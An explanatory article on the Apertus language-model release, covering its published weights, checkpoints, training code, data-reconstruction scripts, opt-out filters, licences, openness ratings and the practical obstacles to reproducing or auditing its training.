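# What the Apertus release made public: weights, checkpoints, training code and data scripts

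## What was released, when and on what terms

Apertus is a family of large language models developed by two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) through the Swiss AI Initiative. The first models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, were released on 2 September 2025. The name is Latin for "open", and the developers published their code, data scripts and checkpoints saved during training along with the finished models. According to EPFL's launch announcement, *Apertus*, CSCS contributed more than 10 million GPU hours on its Alps supercomputer to Apertus and related models. The ETH Board, which oversees the two universities, and the telecommunications company Swisscom also contributed.

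In *Apertus*, the technical report on version 1, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) argue that most developers of existing open models disclose little about their training data and disregard the wishes of its owners. They also object that most of these models serve only a handful of languages. Their own training text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English.

### From source data to a usable model

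The team trained Apertus on public datasets, mostly large collections of web pages such as FineWeb-2, with code and mathematics added. Before training, it removed personal information and toxic text. If a site's robots.txt file, which asks named crawlers to stay away, blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, the team also removed that site's pages, including older copies. A tokenizer then split the remaining text into tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes.

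In pretraining, the long first phase, the model learns to predict the next token in this text. The team trained both sizes of Apertus on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 GPUs. They used a variant of the Goldfish loss, a training objective that skips a small share of tokens to make the model less likely to memorize passages. They also saved intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights (its learned numbers). They then trained the model further on long documents so that it could handle up to 65,536 tokens at once. The result is a base model, which continues a text but does not reliably answer questions.

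Post-training turns the base model into an instruct model, which follows instructions and holds conversations. For version 1, the team used supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, then a preference-alignment method called QRPO. The team trained with Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's framework for spreading training over many GPUs. Most users run models with other software, such as Hugging Face's Transformers library, so the weights must be converted to another format before they can load them.

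### Degrees of openness

The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, publishes the weights but not the training data or the full training method. The developer of a fully open model also publishes the training code, and either the training data or the means to rebuild it. Version 1 of Apertus came with scripts that rebuild the training data from public source datasets, but not with a single finished corpus to download.

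Outsiders can use these materials in three ways. Exact reproduction means rerunning training on the same data in the same order to obtain the same model, as far as hardware allows. A single missing source file or unrecorded setting can prevent this. Approximate reproduction means following the published method to train a model that behaves similarly, without matching the original weights, so close substitutes for lost data are often enough. Both need a great deal of computing power at these model sizes. An audit checks one specific claim about the model, its data or its training against published evidence, and it needs far less computing power because it involves no retraining. For example, checking whether the team excluded a particular newspaper's website requires the filter lists and the source data.

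In its announcement, EPFL promises "full reproducibility of the training process" but doesn't say which of these it means. Hernández-Cano and colleagues emphasize audits, which they say the release allows at every step of development.

### The September 2025 inventory

The code is on GitHub and the models and datasets are on Hugging Face, both under the account name swiss-ai. The table follows the technical report and adds the data scripts, which the 70B base model's card (Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*) links to, and the opt-out datasets listed in the European Open Source AI Index's *Apertus* entry.

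| Item | Host | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B-2509, Apertus-70B-2509 | Hugging Face | Base models, for study or further training |
| Apertus-8B-Instruct-2509, Apertus-70B-Instruct-2509 | Hugging Face | Instruct models, for conversation and applications |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Hugging Face, on branches of the model repositories | Studying how the model changed during training |
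| pretrain-data | GitHub | Data reconstruction scripts |
| Megatron-LM | GitHub | The team's modified copy of the training framework |
| pretrain-code | GitHub | Scripts for pretraining and long-context training |
| posttraining | GitHub | Code for fine-tuning and alignment |
| posttraining-data | GitHub | Preparation of the post-training data |
| evals | GitHub | Evaluation suite |
| apertus-format | GitHub | Conversation format of the instruct models |
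| hfconverter | GitHub | Conversion of weights to the Hugging Face format |
| apertus-finetuning-recipes | GitHub | Recipes for adapting the models |
| Opt-out tags for three FineWeb datasets, lists of blocked domains, collected robots.txt files | Hugging Face | Applying and checking the robots.txt opt-outs |
| apertus-pretrain-toxicity | Hugging Face | Classifier for toxic text |
| apertus-pretrain-gutenberg, apertus-pretrain-poisonandcanaries | Hugging Face | Data for research on memorization and data poisoning |
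| apertus-posttrain-romansh | Hugging Face | Fine-tuning data in Romansh |
| africa-sft, africa-preferences | Hugging Face | Fine-tuning and preference data for African languages |
| switzerland_qa | Hugging Face | Test questions about Switzerland |

The report also lists apertus-memorization, which is part of the team's work on verbatim recall, and about seventeen publications on parts of the method, from the optimizer to the tokenizer. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of the report at the ACL conference in July 2026.

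### Licence, usage policy and gate

The weights carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, including commercially, as long as they keep the licence text and notices. Version 1 also has an acceptable-use policy, dated 1 September 2025 and issued in the name of the Swiss National AI Institute, a partnership of ETH Zurich and EPFL. Users who accept the policy agree to "indemnify, defend, and hold harmless" the two universities against third-party claims that arise from their use of the model. They also accept responsibility, as independent controllers under data protection law, for any personal data they process with it.

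Apache 2.0 imposes neither duty on ordinary users. Participants in *Apertus*, a forum thread at the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, identified the indemnity clause as a possible extra restriction. On their reading, if someone accepts the policy and then passes on the unmodified model under Apache 2.0, the recipients have to follow only Apache 2.0. This is forum opinion that no court has tested, but it fits how the two documents work, because the licence is passed on with the files while the policy depends on a user's agreement.

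Hugging Face collects that agreement through a gate, a form that users must accept before downloading. Version 1 had a gate. A mirror of the 8B Instruct model card from November 2025 contains the prompt with the policy text, and the forum participants describe accepting the policy to download. Version 1 no longer appears to have the gate. Copies of two version 1 cards from summer 2026, the 70B base card and Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus 8B Instruct 2509*, show no access notice.

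To download version 1.5, users must log in, accept Apache 2.0 and a new usage policy, and agree to share their email address and username with the makers, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's model card, *Apertus v1.5 8B*. Hack Apertus, a hackathon series, gives entrants the same instruction for version 1.5 in *Build on Apertus*, but attaches no such note to the older 8B Instruct model. These requirements are a small obstacle for auditors, since anyone with a free account can meet them, but they rule out anonymous downloads.

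In the first policy, the makers promised to regularly supply a file of hash values that users could apply as a filter to keep deleted personal data out of the model's output. In mid-2026 the version 1 cards still stated that no output filter was available. For version 1.5, the makers instead intend to update the filters in their data pipeline and release new weights at least twice a year, and they advise users to switch to the new weights every six months. Anyone auditing a particular set of weights should therefore keep a copy and record its version.

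### Later releases

In April 2026 the Swiss AI Initiative's Hugging Face page still listed only the four original models and the toxicity classifier. Version 1.1 followed, with smaller models of 0.5, 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues made these by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, and describe the work in *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026). They ran the original 8B model over about 1.7 trillion tokens from the last phase of its pretraining data. At every position they stored the 256 most probable next tokens with their probabilities, which filled about 1.5 petabytes. The small models then trained mainly to match those probabilities. The whole process took less than 12% of the computation used to pretrain the 8B model.

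The same team also produced quantized versions, which store each weight in fewer bits so the model fits on a phone or a smaller graphics card. Panferov and colleagues count 24 new checkpoints: three base models, three instruct models, eight quantized versions for NVIDIA hardware and ten for Apple devices. Some are compressed copies of the original 8B model. The project's home page, Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*, gives 15 June as the release date of Apertus Mini, a set of 16 small models that demonstrate the same two techniques.

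Version 1.1 reused the original pretraining data. This is weak evidence of what someone outside the project could do with the release, because several of version 1.1's authors, including Panferov, had worked on Apertus itself.

CSCS (2026) announced the release of version 1.5 on 24 July 2026. It again has 8B and 70B models, which accept text, images and audio but answer only in text. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) explain in *Apertus 1.5*, the technical report that followed in October, that the team continued pretraining from the version 1 models, using about 4 trillion more tokens for the 8B and 2 trillion for the 70B. Reproducing version 1.5 exactly would therefore require either reproducing version 1 first or starting from its published weights.

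The longer post-training of version 1.5 left more stages to publish. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) came reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trained the models on pairs of better and worse answers. The 8B model alone had a final stage, SDPO, which aligned it with the Apertus charter, a published statement of principles. In October 2026 the Swiss AI Initiative's page, by then up to 31 models and 35 datasets, showed these repositories:

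| Stage | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Apertus-v1.5-8B-base | Apertus-v1.5-70B-base |
| SFT | Apertus-v1.5-8B-SFT | Apertus-v1.5-70B-SFT |
| RLVR | Apertus-v1.5-8B-RLVR | Apertus-v1.5-70B-RLVR |
| DPO | Apertus-v1.5-8B-DPO | Apertus-v1.5-70B (final model) |
| SDPO | Apertus-v1.5-8B (final model) | Not part of the 70B's training |

There is no separate 70B DPO repository because the 70B model was finished at that point. Xu and colleagues use the suffix RL where the Hugging Face page has RLVR. Between SFT and RLVR, the team ran a second round of fine-tuning on long documents, which has no separate repository. On RULER, a test of retrieval from long inputs, the 8B model's score at 128,000 tokens rose from 18.9% before this round to 59.5% after it.

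Few people had downloaded the stage models by then. The page showed 9 downloads for the 8B DPO model and 699,000 for the finished 8B model, although the stage models had probably been online for a shorter time.

### How outside indexes rate the release

Two outside indexes place Apertus at or near the top for openness. Both grade what a developer has published, without rebuilding the data or rerunning the training. A high mark therefore means that the materials exist and carry usable licences, but it does not show whether they work.

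Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gives the 8B and 70B Instruct models of Apertus version 1 a score of 89 out of 100 in its *Openness Index*. This is 16 out of 18 points, rescaled to 100 as the company's *Openness Index Methodology* describes.

| Component | Apertus Instruct | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Availability: access to weights and their licence | 6 | 6 |
| Transparency: access to training data | 3 | 3 |
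| Transparency: licence of training data | 1 | 3 |
| Transparency: disclosure of method and licence of code | 6 | 6 |

Both missing points come from the data licence. Artificial Analysis scores data by the most restrictive licence in the mix, and gives a 1 when commercial use is allowed but attribution is required. A developer who assembles a corpus from other people's datasets can hardly avoid an attribution requirement. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models and the Institute of Foundation Models' K2-V2 have the same component scores, so the index does not distinguish Apertus from its closest peers. Version 1.5 was not among the models scoring 89 in early December 2026.

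The full marks for availability are questionable because they require a licence with "no meaningful limitations". Apache 2.0 meets that requirement on its own, but it is less clear that it does when combined with a promise to indemnify two universities.

The European Open Source AI Index, a project supported by the Dutch Research Council, ranked Apertus second in August 2026, behind YuLan from China's Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence and ahead of BLOOMZ and OLMo. Its 14 criteria cover data, weights, code, documentation, scientific papers, ease of access and licences. A September 2025 copy of its Apertus entry lists no preprint or peer-reviewed paper, though both now exist. The licence criterion is whether approved open-source licences cover the whole project, including data sources, but the note beside it mentions only the model's Apache 2.0 licence. The entry has no information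 on the data licences, for which Artificial Analysis deducted two points.

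## Rebuilding the pretraining data

To rebuild the Apertus pretraining text with the scripts in the pretrain-data repository, an outsider has to download the source datasets, run the team's filters and mix the results in the proportions for each stage of training. The Swiss AI Initiative says on the page for its opt-out tools that the team did not upload the filtered text because of "data distribution restrictions". It doesn't name the restrictions, but copyright is likely one of them. FineWeb-2's licence, for example, allows redistribution of the collection but doesn't cover the rights in each web page, which stay with the page's owner.

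### Source datasets

Hernández-Cano and colleagues list these sources for version 1:

| Kind of text | Datasets |
|---|---|
| English web pages | FineWeb-Edu, FineWeb-HQ, DCLM-Edu |
| Web pages in other languages | FineWeb-2, FineWeb-2-HQ |
| Code | StarCoderData, StarCoder Edu, Stack v2 Edu |
| Mathematics | FineMath, InfiMM-WebMath, MegaMath |
| Encyclopedia and translations | Clean Wikipedia, EuroParl, ParaDocs |
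| Instructions and tasks | EuroBlocks, the commercially usable part of Flan |
| Books, for long-context training | Institutional Books 1.0 |

The English web datasets are overlapping selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. FineWeb is a cleaned version of that archive, and FineWeb-Edu keeps the pages that a classifier rated as educational. Its looser edition, Score-2, keeps about 33% of FineWeb, and the stricter Score-3 keeps about 10%. DCLM-Edu comes from running the same classifier on a different selection from Common Crawl.

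An exact reproduction requires version 2.0.1 of FineWeb-2, the version the team used. By summer 2025, the default branch on Hugging Face's *fineweb-2* page held version 2.1.0, so anyone who downloads the dataset without choosing a version gets different files.

StarCoder Edu is the team's annotated copy of StarCoderData. A language model, Qwen-Coder2.5, rated part of the code in each programming language, and the team trained smaller models on those ratings to score the rest. Anyone who recomputes the scores instead of reusing the originals will probably select slightly different files.

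### The robots.txt filter

The team ranked web domains by how much text they contributed to FineWeb and FineWeb-2. It then tried to download the January 2025 robots.txt file for each of the top million English and top million non-English domains. Because the two lists overlap and some sites were no longer online, it got far fewer than 2 million files.

The team checked each file for rules aimed at 11 AI crawlers, including OpenAI's GPTBot and Common Crawl's CCBot, or at all crawlers. It then removed the blocked content from all of the 2013–2024 data, even where the owner had allowed crawling at the time. The team estimates that this reduced the English tokens by about 8% and the multilingual tokens by about 4%.

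The team kept text from any site for which it had no robots.txt file. These sites included ones that had gone offline, whose owners could no longer opt out this way. They also seem to have included smaller sites outside the top million, since the team never requested their robots.txt files.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues write that they removed any content a robots.txt file blocks, which could be one folder of a site, but the Swiss AI Initiative writes on its project page that it removed every domain whose file blocks an AI crawler. The published lists of blocked domains are even broader, because they include a domain if any of its subdomains blocks any of the crawlers. The English list has about 488,000 entries, nearly half of the million domains, yet the robots.txt filter removed only 8% of the English tokens. The team therefore probably filtered page by page, and anyone who uses the list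 as a filter would remove much more text than the team did.

Small differences of this kind may not matter much for an approximate reproduction. In experiments reported on the project page with 1.5-billion-parameter models, leaving out the opted-out sites had almost no effect on general knowledge. The models did worse in biomedicine, where major publishers have opted out.

### Personal data and toxic text

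To remove personal data, the team replaced email addresses, IP addresses and IBAN bank account numbers with anonymous markers. It found them with regular expressions, patterns that match text of a fixed form. These patterns do not catch names, phone numbers or postal addresses. The team did not run them on code and mathematics, where they often produce false matches.

The toxicity filter covers nine languages: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. For each language, the team trained a small classifier on texts labelled for violence and several kinds of bias, counting a text as toxic if it scored above zero on any of these. It then scored documents from FineWeb and FineWeb-2 and dropped the highest-scoring 5% in each language, regardless of how much toxic text that language contained.

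A large part of the English data never went through this filter. The team did not apply it to FineWeb-Edu or DCLM-Edu because it considered them already filtered by their selection for educational content. FineWeb-Edu was the only English web dataset in the first of the five training stages, and DCLM-Edu was the only one in the last two. The filter can therefore only have affected English web text in Stages 2 and 3, which used FineWeb-HQ, and the 8B model skipped Stage 2.

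### What the published filter data can show

The team published several by-products of these filters. The row counts below come from Swiss AI Initiative's *robots-txt* (2025), a collection on Hugging Face.

| By-product | Size | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance tags for FineWeb, FineWeb-2 and FineWeb-Edu | 1.28 billion, 3.56 billion and 1.28 billion rows | Whether a document passes the opt-out filter |
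| Blocked-domain lists | 488,000 English and 334,000 multilingual domains | Whether any part of a site restricts AI crawlers |
| Saved robots.txt files | 792,000 rows | Whether the decision on a site follows from its rules |
| robots-checker | Python package | Whether a particular web address passes |
| Toxicity classifiers | Nine languages | How the filter scores a given text |

A newspaper that wants to know whether the team honoured its opt-out can read the saved copy of its robots.txt file, run its article addresses through robots-checker, and compare the results with the tags on the matching FineWeb documents. This shows what the filter should have done, but to confirm that the articles are absent from the training text, the newspaper would still have to rebuild the relevant part of that text.

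The FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu tag sets have the same rounded number of rows, although the standard FineWeb-Edu contains only about a tenth of FineWeb. Either the FineWeb tags cover only part of that dataset or the displayed count is wrong, so an auditor should check the coverage first. DCLM-Edu and the mathematics datasets have no ready-made tags, so an outsider would have to check them by web address.

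The OSAI Index, the European openness index that ranked Apertus second, counts the base model's training data as released. It links to the three tag sets as evidence, but these only mark whether each document is compliant.

### The five-stage mixture

The team changed the mixture during training, adding more mathematics and choosing web pages more strictly. The table gives the number of tokens available in each stage, in billions, and the share that the 70B model was trained on. The totals and shares follow from the dataset sizes and stage lengths that Hernández-Cano and colleagues report.

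| Stage of the 70B run | English web | Multilingual web | Code | Maths | Other | Total available | Consumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0–5 trillion tokens) | 4,815 | 3,557 | 235 | 32 | 2 | 8,641 | 58% |
| 2 (5–9 trillion) | 5,243 | 3,557 | 235 | 32 | 2 | 9,069 | 44% |
| 3 (9–12 trillion) | 5,243 | 3,556 | 235 | 311 | 1 | 9,346 | 32% |
| 4 (12–13.5 trillion) | 1,619 | 986 | 234 | 66 | 0 | 2,905 | 52% |
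| 5 (13.5–15 trillion) | 1,619 | 986 | 250 | 66 | 57 | 2,978 | 50% |

"Other" in the first three stages means test passages that the team inserted for research on memorization and data poisoning. In Stage 5 it means Wikipedia, translations and task data. The 8B model stayed on the Stage 1 mixture until 7 trillion tokens and then went straight to Stage 3.

Finding a document in a rebuilt dataset doesn't prove that a model trained on it, because neither model used all the data available in Stage 1. That stage had about 8.64 trillion tokens, of which the 70B model used 5 trillion (58%) and the 8B model 7 trillion (81%). If the team sampled evenly and a writer finds her essay in a correctly rebuilt Stage 1 pool, there is a 58% chance that the 70B model trained on it in that stage and an 81% chance that the 8B model did. To find out whether either did, she would also need the order in which the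 training program read the data.

A search that finds nothing is more conclusive. If the rebuilt pool matches the original and the essay isn't in it, neither model trained on the essay in Stage 1. Each later stage needs its own check because the English sources changed. But much of the multilingual text was available again in Stages 2 and 3, so the models may have trained on some of it more than once.

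The long-context training followed Stage 5 and used another 225 billion tokens. About 70% came from the Stage 5 mixture, 20% from long web documents and 10% from Institutional Books, a collection of scanned public-domain books. The team kept only books published after 1900, dropped poor scans and removed page numbers and tables of contents. Rebuilding this phase also requires repeating those steps.

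### A full-text index of the training data

A search engine over the data would spare auditors much of this work. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes one that covers 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens the paper counts as Apertus training data. The researchers ran Elasticsearch, a widely used search program, on the Alps supercomputer. Elasticsearch splits the text into parts, indexes them in parallel and supports approximate matches and combined search terms. Infinigram, the tool behind the previous largest index of this kind, finds only exact text.

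The index covers all the Stage 1 datasets but leaves out several that were added later, including DCLM-Edu, MegaMath and Wikipedia. Its 8.6 trillion tokens also include text that the models were never trained on, so it covers a smaller part of the training than the two totals suggest. A match in the index, like one in a rebuilt pool, shows only that a document was available.

Altemir Mariñas and colleagues searched for harmful material with three lists of terms. Two contain slurs and obscenities in several languages, and the third contains 17 chemicals linked to weapons or explosives. They report raw counts because earlier research suggests that memorization depends on how often something appears in the training data. The chemical counts are a weak measure of danger because the list includes glycerine and nitric acid, which have many ordinary uses. Outsiders can't freely repeat all of the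 searches because the publisher of one of the slur lists gives it only to research teams that apply.

All four researchers, from EPFL and the Swiss university HES-SO Valais-Wallis, are also listed as contributors to Apertus, so their work is an internal audit. They ran it on the same supercomputer that trained the models. But they published their code, so another group could build its own index after rebuilding the data. That group would need fast storage, because disk delays limited the team to roughly 10,000 documents per second. At that rate, a billion documents take more than a day.

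### Storage, licences and access

FineWeb-2 alone takes up about 8 terabytes compressed, according to the Danish digital agency's data catalogue entry *fineweb 2* (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, 2025). A full rebuild also needs several other large datasets and room for the filtered copies. The toxicity filter adds a lot of computation because a language model has to process each document before the classifier can score it. An auditor interested in one language or one dataset can avoid most of this storage and computation.

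A rebuild also depends on organizations outside the project keeping their datasets online. If one withdraws a dataset or deletes an old version, the scripts cannot recover it.

Each source also has its own licence. In post-training, the team rejected datasets with share-alike licences, which require people to release adapted versions on the same terms. The team was less strict with the pretraining data, which included 33 billion tokens of share-alike Wikipedia text in Stage 5. These licences matter most to someone who wants to publish a rebuilt corpus, since they would have to follow the terms of every source in it.

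### Version 1.5

The makers published less of the text preparation for version 1.5 at its release. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), dated 17 July, links to the version 1 text pipelines and describes those for version 1.5 as "soon to come". On the model card, the Swiss AI Initiative promised the training pipelines "in the coming weeks". The released code that Xu and colleagues list in their October report includes preparation code for image, audio and post-training data, but not pretrain-data. They also link to apertus-data-transparency, a repository that records the version and licence of each source.

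Outsiders can still try to rebuild the text approximately. The Swiss National AI Institute says the team used the same codebase for version 1.5, with the same personal-data filter and only slight technical changes. Xu and colleagues also publish the proportions of the data mix. In the first two stages, DCLM-Edu made up 47.5% of the text and an improved version of FineWeb-2-HQ made up 20.1%. In the final stage, the share of mathematics and code rose from 15% to 41%. Two of the new sources come from NVIDIA, under the company's own licence.

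The images are harder to rebuild. Some datasets contain only web addresses, so the team had to download the pictures from the original sites, and some addresses no longer worked. Someone who repeats the download later will probably find more images missing. The raw copy of MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with their images, takes up about 700 terabytes. The downloads also resembled web crawling, and repeated requests to sites that had refused access could have got the supercomputer's shared internet address blocked.

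Opt-outs are also harder to check for images. The team had not collected robots.txt files for the sites behind most of MINT-1T, so accepting only domains in its collection would have removed about 96% of the dataset. It instead used the same rule as for text, which removes only known opt-outs, and lost about 2%. Where a dataset gave only the address of an image host, the team recorded that it could not apply the filter.

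Xu and colleagues write that when a page's owner opts out, the team also excludes copies from before the opt-out. But the Swiss National AI Institute states that version 1.5 reused version 1's robots.txt list from January 2025, although its newest training data dates from April 2026. A site that opted out between those dates could therefore still have older pages in the data.

### The EU training-data summaries

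The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official template. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin grades these summaries for transparency and usefulness. The grades cover how well providers fill in the template, not whether the summary matches the data.

AIAL gave the version 1 summary an A for transparency (92.9%) and an A+ for usefulness (97.1%), the highest scores in its initial research. It still asked for more precise categories of content, such as educational web pages or code, and for a list of the EU languages covered.

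The version 1.5 summary at first scored much lower than version 1's. In August 2026, AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gave it a C for transparency (54.2%) and a C+ for usefulness (61.0%). The section on crawlers scored close to zero because the makers had ticked "Yes" when asked whether they used them but gave no details. The other sections scored almost the same as for version 1. The makers may have ticked "Yes" because of the image downloads, which work much like crawling, but they have not confirmed this.

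By December the grades had risen to B+ and A+ in AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an overview of summaries from across the industry. The overview doesn't explain the rise, but one possible cause is a fuller answer about crawlers, since that section had lowered the first grades. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a C+ and a D+, and two summaries from the French company Pleias rank above Apertus.

The July summary also has a gap in its licence information. The Swiss National AI Institute states there that it excluded share-alike data, yet it lists People's Speech, a collection of recorded speech, as "CC-BY-SA / CC-BY", and CC-BY-SA is a share-alike licence. For two other collections with mixed licences, one legal and one medical, the institute says it used only the suitably licensed parts, but it doesn't say this for People's Speech. Xu and colleagues treat the spreadsheet in apertus-data-transparency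 as the authoritative record of which parts they used, so an auditor should start there.

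## Pretraining code, logs and intermediate checkpoints

Once outsiders have rebuilt the pretraining text, they can train on it with the team's modified Megatron-LM and the launch scripts in pretrain-code. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025), the technical report on version 1, links to the main runs' public logs on Weights & Biases, a service for tracking training.

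### From tokenized text to saved weights

The text must first be converted into tokens, which are stored as numbers. According to the guide on the front page of Swiss AI's *Megatron-LM* repository, the datatrove library writes the tokens to one set of files and an index to another. Apertus's vocabulary of 131,072 tokens is large enough that each token takes up 4 bytes, so the 8.64 trillion tokens available in Stage 1 fill about 35 terabytes. One four-GPU node of the Alps supercomputer produced about 70 million tokens per second, so it would need about 34 hours for Stage 1.

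Another script combines datasets in chosen proportions, without repeating any text, until one of them runs out. The launcher then submits the training job to Slurm, the program that allocates time on the supercomputer. Each job has a time limit, so the launcher saves a checkpoint ten minutes before the job ends, and the next job continues from there.

The last step converts the checkpoint to the Hugging Face format. Swiss AI's *Multimodal Checkpoint Converter to HuggingFace* describes the tool for this, which needs 2 parallel processes for an 8B model and 32 for a 70B model. The tool can also check that the converted model gives the same output as the original.

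Swiss AI wrote the Megatron-LM guide for users of Alps. The guide contains that machine's file paths, and its example trains a Llama 3 model. An outsider therefore needs pretrain-code for the Apertus settings and will probably have to adapt the scripts to another cluster.

### Settings a rerun must match

Apertus differs from a standard Llama-style model in its activation function, a formula that transforms values inside each layer. The team used xIELU, in which the model learns the two constants αp and αn separately for each layer:

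- for x > 0: αp·x² + 0.5x
- for x ≤ 0: αn·(eˣ − 1) − αn·x + 0.5x

Apertus also uses an unusual optimizer, AdEMAMix, to update the weights after each training step. Adam, the common choice, follows a running average of recent gradients, the directions of change that would reduce the model's error. AdEMAMix adds a second, much slower average that reaches back roughly 10,000 steps at the team's settings.

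In trials on 1.5-billion-parameter models, AdEMAMix lowered the training loss (the model's prediction error) from 2.037 to 2.002, and xIELU lowered it to 1.997. A 3-billion-parameter model that combined all the team's changes matched the baseline's loss with 30–40% fewer tokens.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, rises over the first 16.8 billion tokens and then stays constant. At about 13.5 trillion tokens it starts to fall, quickly at first and then more slowly. Because the rate is constant for most of the run, the team could extend training from a planned 9 trillion tokens to 15 trillion without changing the schedule.

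| Setting | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Peak learning rate | 0.00011 | 0.00001 |
| Final learning rate | 0.000011 | 0.000001 |
| Tokens per step at first | 4.2 million | 8.4 million |
| Tokens per step after doubling | 8.4 million | 16.8 million |
| AdEMAMix β1, β2, β3 | 0.9, 0.999, 0.9999 | 0.9, 0.999, 0.9999 |
| AdEMAMix α | 8 | 8 |
| Warm-up of α and β3 | 100,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
| Limit on gradient size | 0.1 | 0.1 |
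| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Pretraining used passages of 4,096 tokens. Long-context training followed in four phases, with passages of about 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. In each phase the team raised the base of the model's position encoding, from 500,000 in pretraining to 1, 2, 4 and finally 12 million. The learning rate stayed at its final pretraining value, apart from a short warm-up at the start of each phase.

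### The Goldfish loss

The Goldfish loss averages the model's prediction error over every token except the masked (skipped) ones:

L(θ) = −(1/|G|) · Σᵢ Gᵢ · log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here P is the probability that the model with weights θ assigns to the correct token xᵢ, given the preceding tokens. Gᵢ is 1 for tokens that count toward the loss and 0 for masked tokens, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. The model still uses a masked token as context for later tokens, but it is not trained to predict it at that position.

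The team masked 2% of tokens, about 0.3 trillion. To choose them, its program multiplies the token IDs in a 50-token window, uses the result to look up an entry in a table of random numbers, and masks the token if the entry is below 0.02. The same 50 tokens always lead to the same decision, so the model can't learn the masked token from an exact copy of the passage elsewhere.

These settings do not limit recall to 50 tokens. One token in 50 is masked on average, but the gaps vary, and about 13% of 100-token stretches contain no masked token. The model may also guess a masked token correctly from the context.

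The main text of the technical report describes the mask as random for each batch, which conflicts with the algorithm in its appendix. An exact rerun would need the same table of random numbers.

### Computing power

Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that pretraining the 70B model took 6.74 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition. They print the short program behind the estimate so readers can check it. The program calculates about 150 billion operations per token for one pass through the model. Training takes roughly three times as many because the computer also works backwards through the layers to find the gradients. Multiplying that total by 15 trillion tokens gives the published figure.

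The main 70B run used around 6 million GPU hours. That fits the reported speed of 723 tokens per second per GPU, at which 15 trillion tokens take about 5.8 million GPU hours. The figure leaves out failures, downtime and the slow early weeks. Including such overheads, the team estimates that a rerun would take about 90 days on 4,096 NVIDIA GH200 chips, or 8.8 million GPU hours, and use 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, an April 2026 slide deck by project co-lead Imanol Schlag, also gives three months on 4,096 GPUs. The original run started on 2,048 GPUs.

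A smaller cluster of 32 GPUs has enough memory to train the 70B model, but at the efficiency the team measured, training would take about 16 years. The 8B model is more realistic for a well-funded outside group. At the reported 6,960 tokens per second per GPU, training it would take about 600,000 GPU hours.

### Obstacles to an exact rerun

An exact rerun requires matching the order of the data as well as having enough computing power. Megatron-LM tracks its position in the data by counting the samples used, regardless of which mixture they came from. The team reset this count each time it changed the mixture, so that the new data would start from the beginning.

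The team also changed the seed, the number that determines how the program shuffles the data. The report's main text mentions new seeds for Stages 3, 4 and 5, but an appendix mentions different seeds for every stage, so it is unclear whether Stage 2 of the 70B run used a new seed. The report's table of settings lists no seeds, so an outsider would have to look for them in the launch scripts.

The team rolled back pretraining twice. The 70B run once produced a loss of NaN ("not a number"), probably because of a hardware fault, and the team returned to an earlier checkpoint and replayed the data. In the 8B run, the team switched to FP8, a less precise number format, at about 8 trillion tokens. Training sped up by 26%, but after roughly 300 billion tokens the loss rose sharply, and the team went back to the 16-bit format. A rerun can skip the discarded steps if the team used the same data after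 each rollback, which the report confirms only for the NaN error. The report's caption to the loss curves describes pretraining as "without major loss spikes or rollbacks" and mentions neither event.

Even with identical data and settings, a rerun would produce different weights from the released ones, because GPUs round their results and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations. That order changes with the number of GPUs and the software version. The team doubled its nodes partway through each run and moved to a newer software container during the project.

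The public logs can help with some of these problems. The loss jumps when the mixture changes, so an outsider can check the jumps against the published step numbers. But they can't recover a seed or the order of the documents from a loss curve.

A partial rerun would be a more practical test. The Apertus team did something similar with the fully open model OLMo 2, running its data-loading program, saving the tokens for the first 20,000 steps, and training Apertus-style models on the same sequence. An outsider could replay the first 20,000 steps of Apertus 8B, about 84 billion tokens, in roughly 3,300 GPU hours at the reported speed. If the loss matched the public logs, that would be good evidence that the rebuilt data and the code are correct for the start of Stage 1.

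### Intermediate checkpoints

Users can download an intermediate checkpoint by choosing its branch of the Hugging Face repository. The OSAI Index lists the base model's weights as "available in many stages". Hernández-Cano and colleagues don't give the number or spacing of the checkpoints on the model card, so outsiders have to work out both from the branch names.

The team saved a checkpoint every 250 training steps to limit the progress lost in a crash. That comes to about 4,600 checkpoints for the 70B model. Their weights alone would take up about 650 terabytes, so the team probably published only some of them. In July 2026, the Swiss AI Initiative also promised intermediate checkpoints for version 1.5.

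To resume training exactly, an outsider needs a full training checkpoint, which Swiss AI says contains the optimizer state, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generators in addition to the weights. The public checkpoints probably lack this additional data, because the model card doesn't mention it and the conversion tools in the Megatron-LM repository convert only the weights. Readers can check by file size, since the 70B weights take up about 140 gigabytes in 16-bit format, while a full training checkpoint for a Llama model of that size takes up 920 gigabytes.

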